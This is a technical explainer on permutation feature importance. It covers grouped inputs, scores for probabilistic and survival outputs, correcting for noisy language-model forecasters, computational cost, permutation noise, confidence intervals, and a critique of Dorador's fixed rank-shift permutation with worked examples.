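Permutation software usually gets a model's predictions through a function that the user writes. Greenwell and Boehmke, whose R package is vip, call this function a prediction wrapper. It takes a model and a table of rows and returns the predictions. For a vendor's service, the wrapper would send the rows over the network and receive the predictions. Other R packages, including iml and ingredients, also handle general models.

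These tools require outcomes as input, but supplying the model's original predictions in place of the outcomes gives a prediction-change score. The original error is then zero, so the rise in squared error equals the squared prediction change.

The wrapper also determines which output the software scores. Greenwell and Boehmke fitted a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic sinking. When they scored it by accuracy, which needs predicted labels, the number of siblings and spouses aboard ranked above the number of parents and children. The order reversed under the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. To show an easy mistake with AUC, they used a wrapper that returned the probability of "yes" while the software treated "no" as the event because it comes first in the alphabet. Sex, the most important input, scored −0.229 with this mistake and 0.229 after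 they corrected the setting. If every input has a negative score, the analyst should check for this mistake before concluding that the model is at fault.

### Columns that belong together

Suppose the utility replaces its weekend variable with seven columns, one per day of the week, with a 1 in the column for the actual day and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). The regression subtracts 80 megawatts for a 1 in either the Saturday or Sunday column and ignores the other columns. Shuffling only the Saturday column creates rows marked as two days, such as Saturday and Tuesday, and rows with no day marked. Every row the shuffle changes is impossible, so the importance score comes entirely from impossible rows.

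Applying one permutation to all seven columns solves this, because each row then receives another row's complete weekday code. The group then has a squared prediction-change score of 2,612, the same as the old weekend variable. The Saturday and Sunday columns score 1,567 each when shuffled separately, or 3,135 together. This sum is too high because it counts an exchange of Saturday for Sunday as two changes of 80 megawatts, although the exchange wouldn't change the forecast.

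It is often easier to permute the original weekday variable and let the wrapper encode it. This also works for other derived columns, such as squared temperature, because the wrapper recomputes them from the shuffled value. Lagged inputs form groups too, but they have additional complications.

An analyst can also group inputs that carry similar information. *Variable's Importance* gives the example of fare and travel class on the Titanic, which are both linked to wealth. If the utility moves both thermometer readings together, the pair gets a loss-increase score of 20,000 for each of forecasters A, B and C, although each reading alone scored only 5,000 for B. The two readings in each altered row also still agree.

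### Probabilities, distributions and survival curves

When forecasts are not single numbers, the prediction-change score needs a suitable distance and the loss-increase score needs a suitable loss. Distances and losses often come in pairs. For example, if the analyst uses squared prediction changes and squared error, the two scores of a correct model agree on average. The scores also agree on average for a model that gives the true probabilities if the analyst pairs squared differences in probability with the Brier score, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence with cross-entropy loss. Vebman explains this divergence as the number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes with the wrong probabilities.

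The choice of pair matters most for rare events. If a shuffle moves the probability of a blackout from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 11%, the squared change is 0.01 either way, but the divergence is about four times as large for the move from 1% to 11%.

A utility might instead forecast a quantile, such as the level that demand should stay below on 95 days out of 100. The distance between two such forecasts is still a number of megawatts. The usual loss, called pinball loss, is 0.95 for each megawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each megawatt by which it falls short.

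Some models predict a whole distribution. Zhou, Iao and Müller (2025), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Predicting Metric Space-Valued Outputs*, define a loss-increase score for any output that has a distance, including distributions and networks. Their models predict the distribution of ages at death in 162 countries and the daily flow of taxi passengers between parts of Manhattan, but they report no importance scores for these. For distributions they use the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared gap between matching quantiles. For two normal distributions, it equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. An input that widens the demand forecast from a standard deviation of 30 megawatts to 60 therefore counts as much as one that moves the mean by 30 megawatts. A score based only on the mean forecast would miss the change in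 standard deviation.

Survival models predict a curve, such as the probability that a patient is still alive at each later date. In *Random Jump Forests*, Bladt and Lemvig (2026) extend the importance score to patients who move between several states, for example from transplant to relapse to death. Their loss is the Brier score, combined over states and averaged over time. They show that for the true model, the rise in this loss equals the mean squared change in the predicted probabilities.

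Outcomes are harder to handle here because some patients leave a study before anything happens to them. Bladt and Lemvig give more weight to the patients who remain. If only half of comparable patients are still under observation after five years, each remaining patient counts twice. The prediction-change score avoids this problem.

Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, scored six models of death from breast cancer on a dataset of 1,936 patients. Three were regressions, one was a forest and two were neural networks. The researchers used identical permutations for every model, so chance differences in shuffling could not favor one model over another. The top three inputs were highly consistent across models, even though the models assigned some patients quite different risks. Chemotherapy ranked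 first, followed by indicators for the genes MKI67 and PGR. A model can use chemotherapy as a sign of how serious the cancer was, so its high rank does not mean that chemotherapy causes deaths.

### Forecasters whose answers vary

A language model queried through an API may give different answers to the same prompt. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, models the output as a function of the prompt and a random component that comes from both the sampling settings and the implementation. Turning sampling off may therefore not remove all the randomness.

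Suppose that repeated answers to a row x have mean m(x) and variance v, and that their errors are independent. If x′ is the altered row, the expected squared difference between one answer to each is

[m(x) − m(x′)]² + 2v

An input that the model ignores then scores 2v instead of zero. The analyst can estimate 2v by querying unchanged rows twice and averaging the squared differences between the two answers, then subtract this estimate from every score before normalizing.

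The altered rows may be noisier than the originals, in which case this correction is too small. A safer method is to query both versions of each row twice. If the answers are a₁ and a₂ for the original row and b₁ and b₂ for the altered one, the product (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) has an expected value of [m(x) − m(x′)]², so there is no floor to subtract. This method takes twice as many model calls as querying each version once.

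Even a small amount of noise can add more to a weak input's measured score than the input itself does. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses and the other 4% was between repeated calls. With the total variance set to 1, v is 0.04 and the floor is 0.08. An input that independently contributes 1% of the variance has a true score of 0.02, but its measured score would be 0.10. Averaging three answers per row, as the researchers did for their main analysis, lowers the floor to about 0.027, which is still larger than the true score.

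Absolute differences are harder to correct for noise. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a control in which a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, ran twice on unchanged inputs. Although each forecast was the median of five answers, the probabilities differed by 0.06 on average between runs, and 12% of the forecasts flipped. Suppose the noise is normal and shuffling an input truly moves every forecast by 0.06. The average absolute change is then about 0.078, and subtracting the 0.06 measured on unchanged inputs leaves 0.018, less than a third of the true change. The squared form is therefore the better choice for a random forecaster.

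Loss-increase scores under squared error have no such floor if the noise is the same for original and altered rows. The noise adds v to the error both before and after the shuffle, so it cancels on average, though it still makes individual scores less precise.

For a language model, the prediction function includes the prompt template, and a different template may produce a different ranking of the inputs. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that language models' predictions from tabular data changed when the researchers renamed the variables or reordered the columns. The measured sensitivity to such irrelevant changes reached 82% when the models learned from examples in the prompt. The analyst should therefore keep the column names, their order and any examples fixed, and alter only the shuffled values. Repeating the same prompt cannot reveal how much the answers depend on its wording.

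## How do random permutations perform on cost and stability?

Permutation importance takes far less computation than methods that retrain the model or test many combinations of inputs. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of repeats. Repeats reduce permutation noise, which is the variation caused by the random choice of shuffles. They don't reduce variation from other sources, such as a different sample of rows or a different training run, which is often larger.

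### Counting the predictions

A dataset with n rows requires n predictions before any shuffling, then n more for every shuffle of every input. With p inputs and B repeats, the total is

n(1 + pB)

Computing permutation importance for 1,000 rows and 50 inputs, with 10 shuffles per input, takes 501,000 predictions, including 1,000 on the unshuffled data. A single shuffle per input reduces the total to 51,000. If a vendor's service takes a tenth of a second per prediction and answers one query at a time, 10 shuffles take about 14 hours and one takes about 85 minutes.

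| Method, for 1,000 rows and 50 inputs | Extra rounds of training | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 1 repeat | 0 | 51,000 |
| Permutation, 10 repeats | 0 | 501,000 |
| LOCO | 50 | 51,000 |
| Permutation, averaged over all pairs of rows | 0 | about 50 million |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | 0 | about 500 million |

LOCO needs no more predictions than a single shuffle per input, but it has to train 50 more models. If training is random, as it is for most neural networks, *xplainfi* recommends refitting several times per input, which multiplies the amount of training again. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to avoid retraining, using a forecaster that averages many small models, each trained on a random subset of the rows and inputs. To estimate its accuracy without the airport temperature, the analyst averages only the small models trained without that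 column. This works only for a forecaster built that way from the start. When few inputs matter, many of the small models include none of them, which reduces accuracy, so Cheng and Zheng's version samples the promising inputs more often.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because 50 inputs have 2⁵⁰ combinations. *xplainfi* instead samples random orders and adds the inputs one at a time, which gives 1 + 50 × 100 = 5,001 combinations for 100 orders. For each combination and each row, it fills in the missing inputs many times and averages the predictions. With 100 fill-ins, a setting from the package's own benchmark, 1,000 rows require about 500 million predictions, although the software can stop early once the scores settle.

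Running time is not always proportional to the number of predictions. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, scores the inputs of its recommendation models every day. On 3 million rows, each input needed a separate 45-minute run, mostly to load the model and the data. After the engineers loaded everything once and tested all the inputs in the same run, each additional input took 41 seconds, and a run of 300 tests finished 54 times faster. An outsider who pays per query would save no money this way, because the number of predictions is the same.

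### All pairs of rows, or two halves

A random shuffle of n rows is one of n! possible orders. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) therefore treats the average over a few random shuffles as an approximation to the average over all of them. Running every shuffle is infeasible with 1,000 rows, but it is also unnecessary, because all shuffles draw their altered rows from the same n(n − 1) possibilities. The all-pairs estimate of Fisher and colleagues averages the loss over all of these rows, so it has no permutation noise. With 1,000 rows, it takes 999,000 predictions per input.

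When an input has few distinct values, the same exact answer takes few extra predictions. The utility's weekend variable has only two values, so each day needs one extra prediction, with that value flipped. The analyst then weights the two predictions by how many of the other days have each value. This takes no more predictions than a single shuffle. An input with k distinct values takes (k − 1)n extra predictions.

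When all pairs would take too long, Fisher and colleagues suggest swapping values between two halves of the data. Let m be n/2. Row 1 exchanges its value of input j with row m + 1, row 2 with row m + 2, and so on. Everything else in each row, including the outcome, stays where it is. The estimate of the error after switching is

(1/n) × sum over i from 1 to m of [ loss of row i with input j from row i + m, plus loss of row i + m with input j from row i ]

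This takes n predictions per input, as many as one shuffle, and involves no random draw.

The estimate is unbiased if the rows are independent draws from the same population. Row i then receives a value that has the same distribution as input j but is independent of row i's outcome and other inputs. Fisher and colleagues define the switched error this way, so each term in the sum has the right expected value, and so does the average. The estimate also avoids the small downward bias of an ordinary shuffle, because no row ever gets its own value back.

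Row order matters if it is related to the data. In a table sorted by temperature, every swap would pair a cool day with a warm one, and the temperature score would be too high. If the rows are independent, putting them in random order before splitting them fixes this.

### How much noise one shuffle adds

For a linear model, the permutation noise has an exact formula. Let β be the coefficient of the input, let zᵢ be its value in row i minus the column's mean, and let S be the sum of the zᵢ². If the shuffle gives row i the value from row π(i), the squared prediction-change score is

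(β²/n) × Σ (zᵢ − z_π(i))² = (2β²/n) × [ S − Σ zᵢ z_π(i) ]

The right-hand side is simpler because shuffling a column doesn't change the sum of its squares. Only the last sum depends on the shuffle. A standard result covers sums of this kind: if two columns each have mean zero and the computer shuffles one of them, the sum of their products has an expected value of zero, and its variance is the product of their two sums of squares divided by n − 1. Here both columns are z, so the variance is S²/(n − 1). Dividing the standard deviation by S gives the noise relative to the score itself, and averaging over B independent shuffles divides it by √B:

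relative standard deviation = 1/√(B(n − 1))

The noise as a percentage of the score doesn't depend on the coefficient or the units. With 101 rows, it is 10% for one shuffle and 3.2% for ten. With 10,001 rows, it is 1% for one shuffle. The absolute form of the score is less noisy in percentage terms. For a normally distributed input and 101 rows, its noise is about 5.6% for one shuffle.

The loss-increase score has more noise, because under squared error it also includes twice the average of r × d, the residual times the change in the forecast. When the analyst scores a least-squares regression on its own training rows, the residuals are uncorrelated with the input, and this term shrinks to −(2β/n) × Σ rᵢ z_π(i). The same result about shuffled columns applies, now with r and z as the two columns. The extra noise, again relative to the score, is

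[ residual standard deviation / (|β| × input standard deviation) ] × 1/√(B(n − 1))

The ratio in brackets compares the model's typical error with the input's typical effect on the forecast. For the airport temperature it is 30/(20 × 5) = 0.3, which adds 3% noise with 101 days and one shuffle. At a ratio of 5, the added noise is 50%. This noise is uncorrelated with the 10% from the prediction changes, so the total is 51%. Ten repeats reduce that total to 16%, so repeats are most useful for the loss-increase scores of weak inputs in small datasets.

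Other models don't have such a simple formula, but the noise often falls in the same way as the number of rows grows. Arun and colleagues prove that for the drop in AUC, the variance across shuffles is at most proportional to 1/n. Their proof uses the fact that if two rows exchange their values of an input, only two predictions change, so the AUC can move by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. This holds for any model that predicts each row separately, but not for one that scores a whole list of rows together, because changing one row could then alter the predictions for all the others. When they shuffled 381 groups of inputs ten times each, using ten times as many rows reduced the typical standard deviation by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, close to the √10 ≈ 3.2 expected if the variance is proportional to 1/n.

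### What repeats cannot reduce

Permutation noise is one of four reasons why two analysts might get different scores for the same input.

| Source of variation | What differs between the analysts | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The random shuffle | More repeats or more rows |
| Rows | The sample of cases used for scoring | More rows |
| Training run | The training data or the random seed | Averaging over several trained models |
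| Choice of model | Which of several equally accurate models they study | Nothing, but they can report the range |

Which sources of variation matter depends on the question. If an auditor wants to know how a deployed model treated last summer's 92 days, the rows and the model are fixed, so permutation noise is the only problem. If the auditor wants to know how the model treats summer days in general, the choice of rows matters too. A claim about what neural networks rely on for this task would also have to hold across training runs.

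Even with many shuffles, the score still varies with the sample of rows. In the linear model, the squared prediction-change score with unlimited shuffles would be exactly proportional to the input's sample variance. For a normally distributed input and 101 rows, that variance has a relative standard deviation of 14%. The score's relative standard deviation is 17% with one shuffle and 14.5% with ten. The split-half estimate uses only 50 pairs of rows and has a relative standard deviation of 20%, so it is somewhat noisier here than a single random shuffle.

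The effect on rankings is similar. Suppose a model has two independent, normally distributed inputs, and the true score of one is 20% higher than that of the other. If both analysts use the same 101 rows, and the scores differ by 20% in those rows too, the order is wrong about 10% of the time with one shuffle and almost never with ten. If each analyst draws a new sample of 101 rows, the order is wrong about 23% of the time with one shuffle and 19% with ten.

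On test data, the loss-increase score also has an error that comes from the outcomes. The residuals of new rows have some chance correlation with the input, and this correlation is the same for every shuffle. The utility's humidity reading has an expected score of 32 on 100 test days. Unlimited repeats would lower the standard deviation of the residual term only from 34 to 24, and the chance of a negative score from about one in six to one in ten. Lowering the standard deviation from 24 to 8 would require nine times as many days, or about ten summers of data.

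For a fixed number of predictions, it is better to use more rows than more repeats. Arun and colleagues compared one shuffle of 150,000 rows with ten shuffles of 15,000 rows, which require the same number of altered predictions. They checked both against a ranking from 1.5 million rows, which was not exact either because it used only one shuffle. Across two model outputs and two accuracy measures, the rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.28 higher with 150,000 rows. This is expected from the formulas above, because permutation noise depends on B × n, which is the same for both, while variation from the rows depends on n alone.

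With 150,000 rows, the ranking from one shuffle had a median correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the average of the other nine. Arun and colleagues conclude that one shuffle is enough to rank inputs at that scale, and suggest three to five for smaller samples when more rows aren't available. They did not test the accuracy of individual scores. For a hospital with only 155 patients, repeated shuffles are still worth the extra computation, though the result will not be precise.

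Importance rankings can change with the sampled rows alone. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) computed exact Shapley-based scores, which involve no random shuffles, for a fixed model of bicycle rentals on 1,000 samples of 50 rows. One ranking of the inputs appeared in 69% of the samples and another in 29%, and the two disagreed about whether the month or the working day came first.

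### New training runs and other good models

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured how much importance rankings change when models are trained on different parts of the data. They split each dataset at random 100 times, retrained the models on each split and compared the top inputs. Their main measure, average overlap, is the share of inputs that two lists have in common, averaged over the top one, top two, top three and so on. Most methods had low overlap, even where the predictions were stable. In one case, permutation importance applied to random forests on a DNA dataset had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3. But no method was the most stable across all datasets, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

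Low overlap can reflect the data rather than a defect in the method. One dataset used by Gan and colleagues has 4,088 genes and only 71 rows. If hundreds of genes are about equally useful, there is no clear top ten, and the list will change with every split. A list from a single training run can hide this.

The order of two near-duplicate inputs can also depend on the training run, and more shuffles would not fix this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports the problem for 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, with inputs ranked by a Shapley-based method. The perimeter and area of the largest cells, which have a correlation of 0.98, switched order 48% of the time. Three other pairs, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, switched 28% to 42% of the time. Published studies had reported these orders as if they were stable.

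Even when training involves no randomness, equally good models can have different importance scores. The airport scores of forecasters A, B and C ran from 20,000 down to zero, and other models can score higher. A forecaster with coefficients of 40 on the airport reading and −20 on the downtown one would make the same forecasts when the thermometers agree, but its airport score would be 80,000. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given class that predict almost as well as a reference model, a range they call model class reliance. Unlike an average over training runs, this range includes good models that the training procedure would never have picked.

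### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation used to compute it. An interval based on the spread of the B repeats therefore measures only permutation noise, and its width would shrink toward zero as B grows, even if the dataset had only ten rows. Neuhof and Benjamini state that an analyst can compute the uncertainty by treating either the repeats or the rows as the sample.

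The all-pairs and split-half estimates of Fisher and colleagues are U-statistics, which are averages of a function over groups of rows, here pairs. If the forecaster is fixed and the rows are independent, these estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, under mild conditions. This holds for any class of model, and the inputs may be correlated.

The standard error of the split-half estimate is especially easy to compute because its pairs share no rows. The analyst computes the loss increase for each pair, takes the standard deviation across pairs, and divides by √(n/2). This standard error reflects both the pairing and the sample of rows. The same calculation works for the prediction-change score.

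Treating the rows as independent is riskier because each row affects the score twice, once when it receives a value and once when it supplies its own value to another row. In the linear model with a normally distributed input and many repeats, a standard error computed across rows is half as large as it should be for the squared prediction-change score. The understatement is smaller for the loss-increase scores of weak inputs, where noise in the outcomes dominates.

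Many users care more about an input's rank than its score, and Neuhof and Benjamini construct confidence intervals for ranks. They test every pair of inputs for a difference in importance, with a correction for the number of tests. If, out of 50 inputs, three are significantly more important than temperature and five are significantly less important, the interval for temperature's rank runs from fourth to 45th. If the tests are valid, all the intervals are correct at once with 95% confidence. The intervals can be wide, which is appropriate when the data can't separate the inputs.

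Föge and colleagues proved the first central limit theorem for permutation importance in random forests. As the numbers of rows and trees grow, the score, after subtracting the true importance and dividing by its standard deviation, approaches a normal distribution. One part of the score's variance falls with the number of rows, and the other falls with the number of trees, each of which has its own random shuffle. Growing more trees therefore reduces the variance in the same way as adding repeats, but it doesn't reduce the part that depends on the rows.

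The theorem's assumptions are strict. The inputs must be independent of one another and uniformly distributed. The regression function (the true conditional mean) must be bounded and additive, with no interactions. The errors must be bounded, and the trees and shuffles must meet technical conditions. Each tree must also train on nearly all the rows, which leaves very few out of bag. Föge and colleagues note that typical forests fail this condition because their trees train on about 63% of the rows.

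Their simulations suggest that some of these conditions matter less than others. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,500 rows each and trained forests in which each tree used two-thirds of the rows. The scores were close to normally distributed for an additive function and for the test function in Dorador's simulations, which contains one interaction, but clearly not for a function with three products of inputs. Even when the scores are normally distributed, an interval must have the right center and width.

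The theorem does not justify confidence intervals for the two thermometers, which are almost perfectly correlated, or for a model with strong interactions. It also cannot support a test of whether an input has any importance, because it assumes that the true importance is above zero. It does not cover neural networks or other classes of model.

Intervals for a training procedure must include the variation between trained models. The usual approach is to split the data k times, train and score a model each time, and look at the spread of the k scores. The splits share most of their training rows, however, so the scores are not independent, and dividing their variance by k gives intervals that are too narrow. A correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio replaces 1/k with

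1/k + (test rows / training rows)

With 25 splits that each train on 90% of the rows, the corrected standard error is 1.9 times the uncorrected one. *xplainfi* offers this correction and describes its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, as improved but still imperfect. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) states that the correction is valid only under strong assumptions, which real data often violate.

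More random draws don't correct an interval that omits a source of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tested 95% intervals for a Shapley-based score on simulated data with 500 rows and five inputs. Coverage ranged from 88% to 98% with 15 sampled orders and from 90% to 100% with 30, and using more than 30 made no material difference. Each setting had only 50 simulated datasets, so the differences between these figures may be due to chance.

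## Can one fixed permutation replace many random ones?

A fixed permutation gives the same score on every run and takes no more predictions than a single random shuffle. Dorador proposed one in December 2025 to replace Breiman's repeated shuffles. In 192 simulated scenarios, it recovered the reference scores better on average than ten random repeats did. But most of that advantage comes from measuring changes in predictions instead of increases in loss, and an arbitrary permutation would have kept it. The permutation Dorador recommends also distorts some scores. It can double one input's score and give a score of zero to another that the model relies on heavily. All figures here come from the first version of the paper, and Dorador has since posted a second.

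### Rank shift and index shift

Dorador considers two fixed permutations. The rank shift sorts an input's values and gives each row the value half the sample away in sorted order, wrapping round at the end. The index shift gives each row the value half the dataset further down, without sorting, and also wraps round. With six days of temperatures, both permutations shift the values by three places.

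| Day | Temperature | After rank shift | After index shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 24 | 35 |
| 2 | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| 3 | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| 4 | 35 | 26 | 31 |
| 5 | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| 6 | 26 | 35 | 28 |

The average squared change in temperature is 55 for the rank shift and 8 for the index shift, compared with 45 over all pairs of different days. The index shift's average is far too low because the second half of the table happens to contain days much like those in the first half. With more rows, such coincidences have less effect.

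If the number of rows is even, the index shift pairs the same rows as the split-half estimate that Fisher and colleagues published earlier. They compared losses, while Dorador compares predictions, as Datta, Sen and Zick did in 2016. The index shift therefore combines two existing ideas. Like the split-half estimate, it is unbiased when the rows are independent. The rank shift is the new part of the proposal, and Dorador calls it optimal.

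### What the proof of optimality covers

Dorador wants a permutation that moves every value as far as possible in rank, and as evenly as possible. The proof places the ranks 0 to n − 1 on a circle, so that the highest rank is next to the lowest. The distance between ranks a and b is then

d(a, b) = min( |a − b|, n − |a − b| )

The distance between two ranks on the circle is the smaller of two numbers that add up to n, so it is at most n/2, rounded down. The smallest displacement in any permutation therefore cannot exceed this limit. A shift by k = n/2, rounded down, moves each value by k ranks, or by n − k if it wraps round. The distance on the circle is k in both cases, so every value reaches the limit.

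The half shift also maximizes the smallest displacement when distance is measured in ordinary ranks instead of around a circle, because a value in the middle of the sorted order can't move more than half the sample in either direction. Dorador rejects the alternative of reversing the sorted order because it leaves the middle values almost where they were.

The proof concerns distances between ranks, but permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions change when an input no longer carries information about the rest of the row. A random shuffle makes a day's new temperature unrelated to its old one, whereas a rank shift makes it a fixed, reversible function of the old one. The average should also include small moves, because two independent days sometimes have similar temperatures. A method that rules them out will tend to give a different answer.

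Dorador wants to avoid random permutations that are partly wasted, such as one that swaps only two values. These almost never occur except in very small datasets. A random shuffle of 1,000 rows leaves one value in place on average.

Arun and colleagues instead define their target as the average over all permutations that their system allows, because there is no reason to prefer any one of them. A single random permutation gives an unbiased estimate of this average, and repeats only reduce the noise. The rank shift has no permutation noise, but its estimate can be biased.

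### How much the rank shift overstates a score

Dorador's paper does not calculate this bias, but it is easy to work out for additive models with independent inputs. Let u be a value's position in the sorted order, running from 0 to 1, and let h(u) be the contribution that the model adds to the forecast at that position. A random permutation has an expected squared prediction change of 2 Var(h), the same benchmark that Föge and colleagues use for the true importance of an input. The rank shift compares h(u) with h(u′), where u′ is half the sample away. In a large sample, its squared prediction change is

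2 Var(h) − 2 Cov( h(u), h(u′) )

The covariance is zero for a random permutation but usually nonzero for the rank shift. If an input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and its contribution equals its value, the rank shift moves every forecast by 1/2, so the average squared change is 1/4. The average squared change under a random permutation is 1/6, so the rank shift's score is 1.5 times as large. The same calculation for other inputs gives the following results.

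| Input and its contribution to the forecast | Random permutation | Rank shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, straight line | 0.167 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Normal, straight line | 2 | 2.65 | 1.33 |
| Binary, half ones | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Binary, 10% ones | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
| Uniform, 20(x − 0.5)² | 4.44 | 8.33 | 1.88 |
| Uniform, sin(4πx) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a balanced binary input, a random permutation leaves about half the rows unchanged, while the rank shift changes every row. If only 10% of the values are 1s, the rank shift turns every 1 into a 0 and an equal number of 0s into 1s, which changes 20% of the rows. A random permutation changes 18%, because it replaces some 1s with other 1s.

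These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one flag applies on half of all days and adds 10 megawatts to the forecast, and another applies on 10% of days and adds 20. A random permutation gives them expected scores of 50 and 72, so the rarer flag ranks first. The rank shift gives them 100 and 80.

This distortion is limited if each contribution only rises or only falls with its input. Relative to the contribution at the median, the contributions of a value from the lower half and its partner from the upper half have opposite signs (or one of them is zero), so their product is never positive, and neither is the covariance. The ratio is therefore at least 1, and it can't exceed 2 because a covariance is never larger in size than the variance. The same limits hold for the absolute form of the score, which is Dorador's default. In such a model, an input that scores at least twice as high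 as another under random permutation can't rank below it under the rank shift.

The relative importance of the variables in the utility's regression hardly changes. The score for temperature rises from 20,000 to about 26,500, and the weekend score rises from 2,612 to 3,657. Temperature's share of their sum stays at 88% because both scores grow by similar factors, 1.33 and 1.4.

### Inputs that the rank shift misses

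If a contribution rises and falls repeatedly, the rank shift can miss it. The function f = sin(4πx) completes two cycles as x goes from 0 to 1. Moving x by 1/2 moves the function by one cycle, so the forecast doesn't change. For a uniform input, the rank-shift score is therefore zero, apart from the effect of small irregularities in the sample, even though the forecast depends only on x. Measuring the rise in loss wouldn't help, because the predictions are the same before and after the shift.

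Something similar could happen in practice. Suppose the utility forecasts demand throughout the year and codes the quarters from 1 to 4. Heating adds 100 megawatts to the forecast in the first quarter, and air conditioning adds 100 in the third. If the four quarters have equal numbers of rows, the rank shift exchanges quarter 1 with quarter 3 and quarter 2 with quarter 4. The forecasts don't change, so the quarter variable gets a score of zero. Its expected score under a random permutation is 5,000.

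Suppose the analyst now numbers the quarters differently, so that the two with high demand have codes 1 and 2. The rank shift then exchanges each high quarter with a low one, and the score is 10,000. The model still makes the same forecast for every day, so the score depends on how the analyst labeled the categories. Dorador writes that rank shifting can handle categorical inputs exactly like continuous ones, because it needs only an ordered sequence of ranks. The procedure does run on any such sequence, but the result can be arbitrary when the categories have no natural order.

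Ties cause a smaller problem. When the rank shift turns weekend days into weekdays, it must turn an equal number of weekdays into weekend days, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which days switch. If the software keeps tied rows in their original order, reordering the table changes which days switch. This doesn't affect an additive model's score, but it can change the score of a model with interactions.

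Adding one random permutation, scored by prediction change, would expose most of these failures. If an input scores about 5,000 under the random permutation and zero under the rank shift, the rank shift has missed that input's contribution. The extra permutation doubles the number of predictions on permuted data, but that is still far fewer than ten repeats require.

### When a fixed permutation has the smaller error

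Dorador also proves a condition under which a fixed permutation is more accurate than an average over B random ones. Let μ be the true importance, Ĩ the score from the fixed permutation, and Î the average score from the random ones. If σ² is the variance of the score from a single random permutation, the fixed permutation has the lower mean squared error exactly when

(Ĩ − μ)² < (E[Î] − μ)² + σ²/B

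This is the usual split of squared error into squared bias and variance. The fixed permutation has no variance once the dataset is given, so all of its error is bias. As Dorador notes, the condition applies to any fixed permutation, optimal or not. The proof about rank distances therefore does not establish that the rank shift meets the condition.

The paper's verbal summary overstates the result. According to the summary, the fixed permutation has the lower mean squared error whenever its excess bias is smaller than the standard error of the random method. The algebra proves only the converse, that the excess bias is smaller than that standard error whenever the fixed permutation has the lower mean squared error. For example, if the random method has a bias of 3 and a standard error of 1, its mean squared error is 10. A fixed permutation with a bias of 3.5 has an excess bias of only 0.5,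 but its squared error is 12.25. The two statements are equivalent if the random method is unbiased.

If μ is the average over all permutations, the rank shift is more accurate than B random shuffles only if its bias is smaller than σ/√B. For the squared prediction change of a linear model with 101 rows, the permutation noise is 10% of the score with one random shuffle and 3.2% with ten. The rank shift's bias is about 33% for a normally distributed input and 50% for a uniform one, so even a single random shuffle is much more accurate for the raw score.

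Shares can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the model is linear and all the inputs have the same distribution, the rank shift multiplies every score by the same factor, which normalization removes, so only the noise matters. In this favorable case, one rank shift does about as well as ten random shuffles. With 101 rows and a normally distributed input, the relative standard deviation from the sample of rows and the pairing together is about 15% for the rank shift, 14.5% for ten random shuffles, and 17% for either one random shuffle or the index shift. (With an even number of rows, such as 100, the index shift only exchanges values within pairs, and its figure rises to 20%.)

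Dorador suggests that analysts check the condition on their own data by comparing the fixed scores with the random average. The check requires the repeated random permutations that the method is supposed to replace, so it makes most sense as a one-time test before routine use.

### The 192 scenarios

Dorador's simulations combine three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows), two numbers of inputs (10 and 100), and two levels of noise in the outcome (standard deviations of 0.1 and 5). The inputs are either independent or mildly correlated, with correlations of 0.3 among the inputs that affect the outcome, 0.15 among the others, and zero between the two groups.

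In half of the scenarios, the outcome is a random linear function of normally distributed inputs, half of which have no effect. In the rest, it comes from a standard test function with a sine term, a squared term and two linear terms, which uses five uniform inputs and ignores the others. For both kinds of outcome, Dorador ran regression and classification, with classification predicting whether the outcome is above its median. Dorador also ran every combination with and without an ℓ1 penalty, which shrinks small coefficients to exactly zero. There are 192 scenarios in total, and Dorador ran each one 50 times.

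Dorador used only linear and logistic regressions because their fitted models provide reference importance scores, which are never negative and add up to one. Even the "nonlinear" scenarios use one of these regressions as the forecaster, and only the process that generates the outcomes is nonlinear. These simulations therefore contain no prediction function like the sine or the quarterly pattern that the rank shift would miss. Within each scenario, all the inputs also have the same distribution, so normalization hides nearly all of the rank shift's bias.

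The baseline is the loss-increase score from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, as described in *Permutation feature importance*. Dorador ran it with one repeat and with ten. Ten repeats is a common choice, which Gan and colleagues also used for their ridge regressions, forests and boosted trees. In the main comparison, all methods used squared differences, and the baseline for classification was the rise in the Brier score. The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores.

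| Scenarios | One repeat | Ten repeats | Index shift | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear outcome | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Regression, nonlinear outcome | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Classification, linear outcome | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Classification, nonlinear outcome | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.942 | 0.953 |

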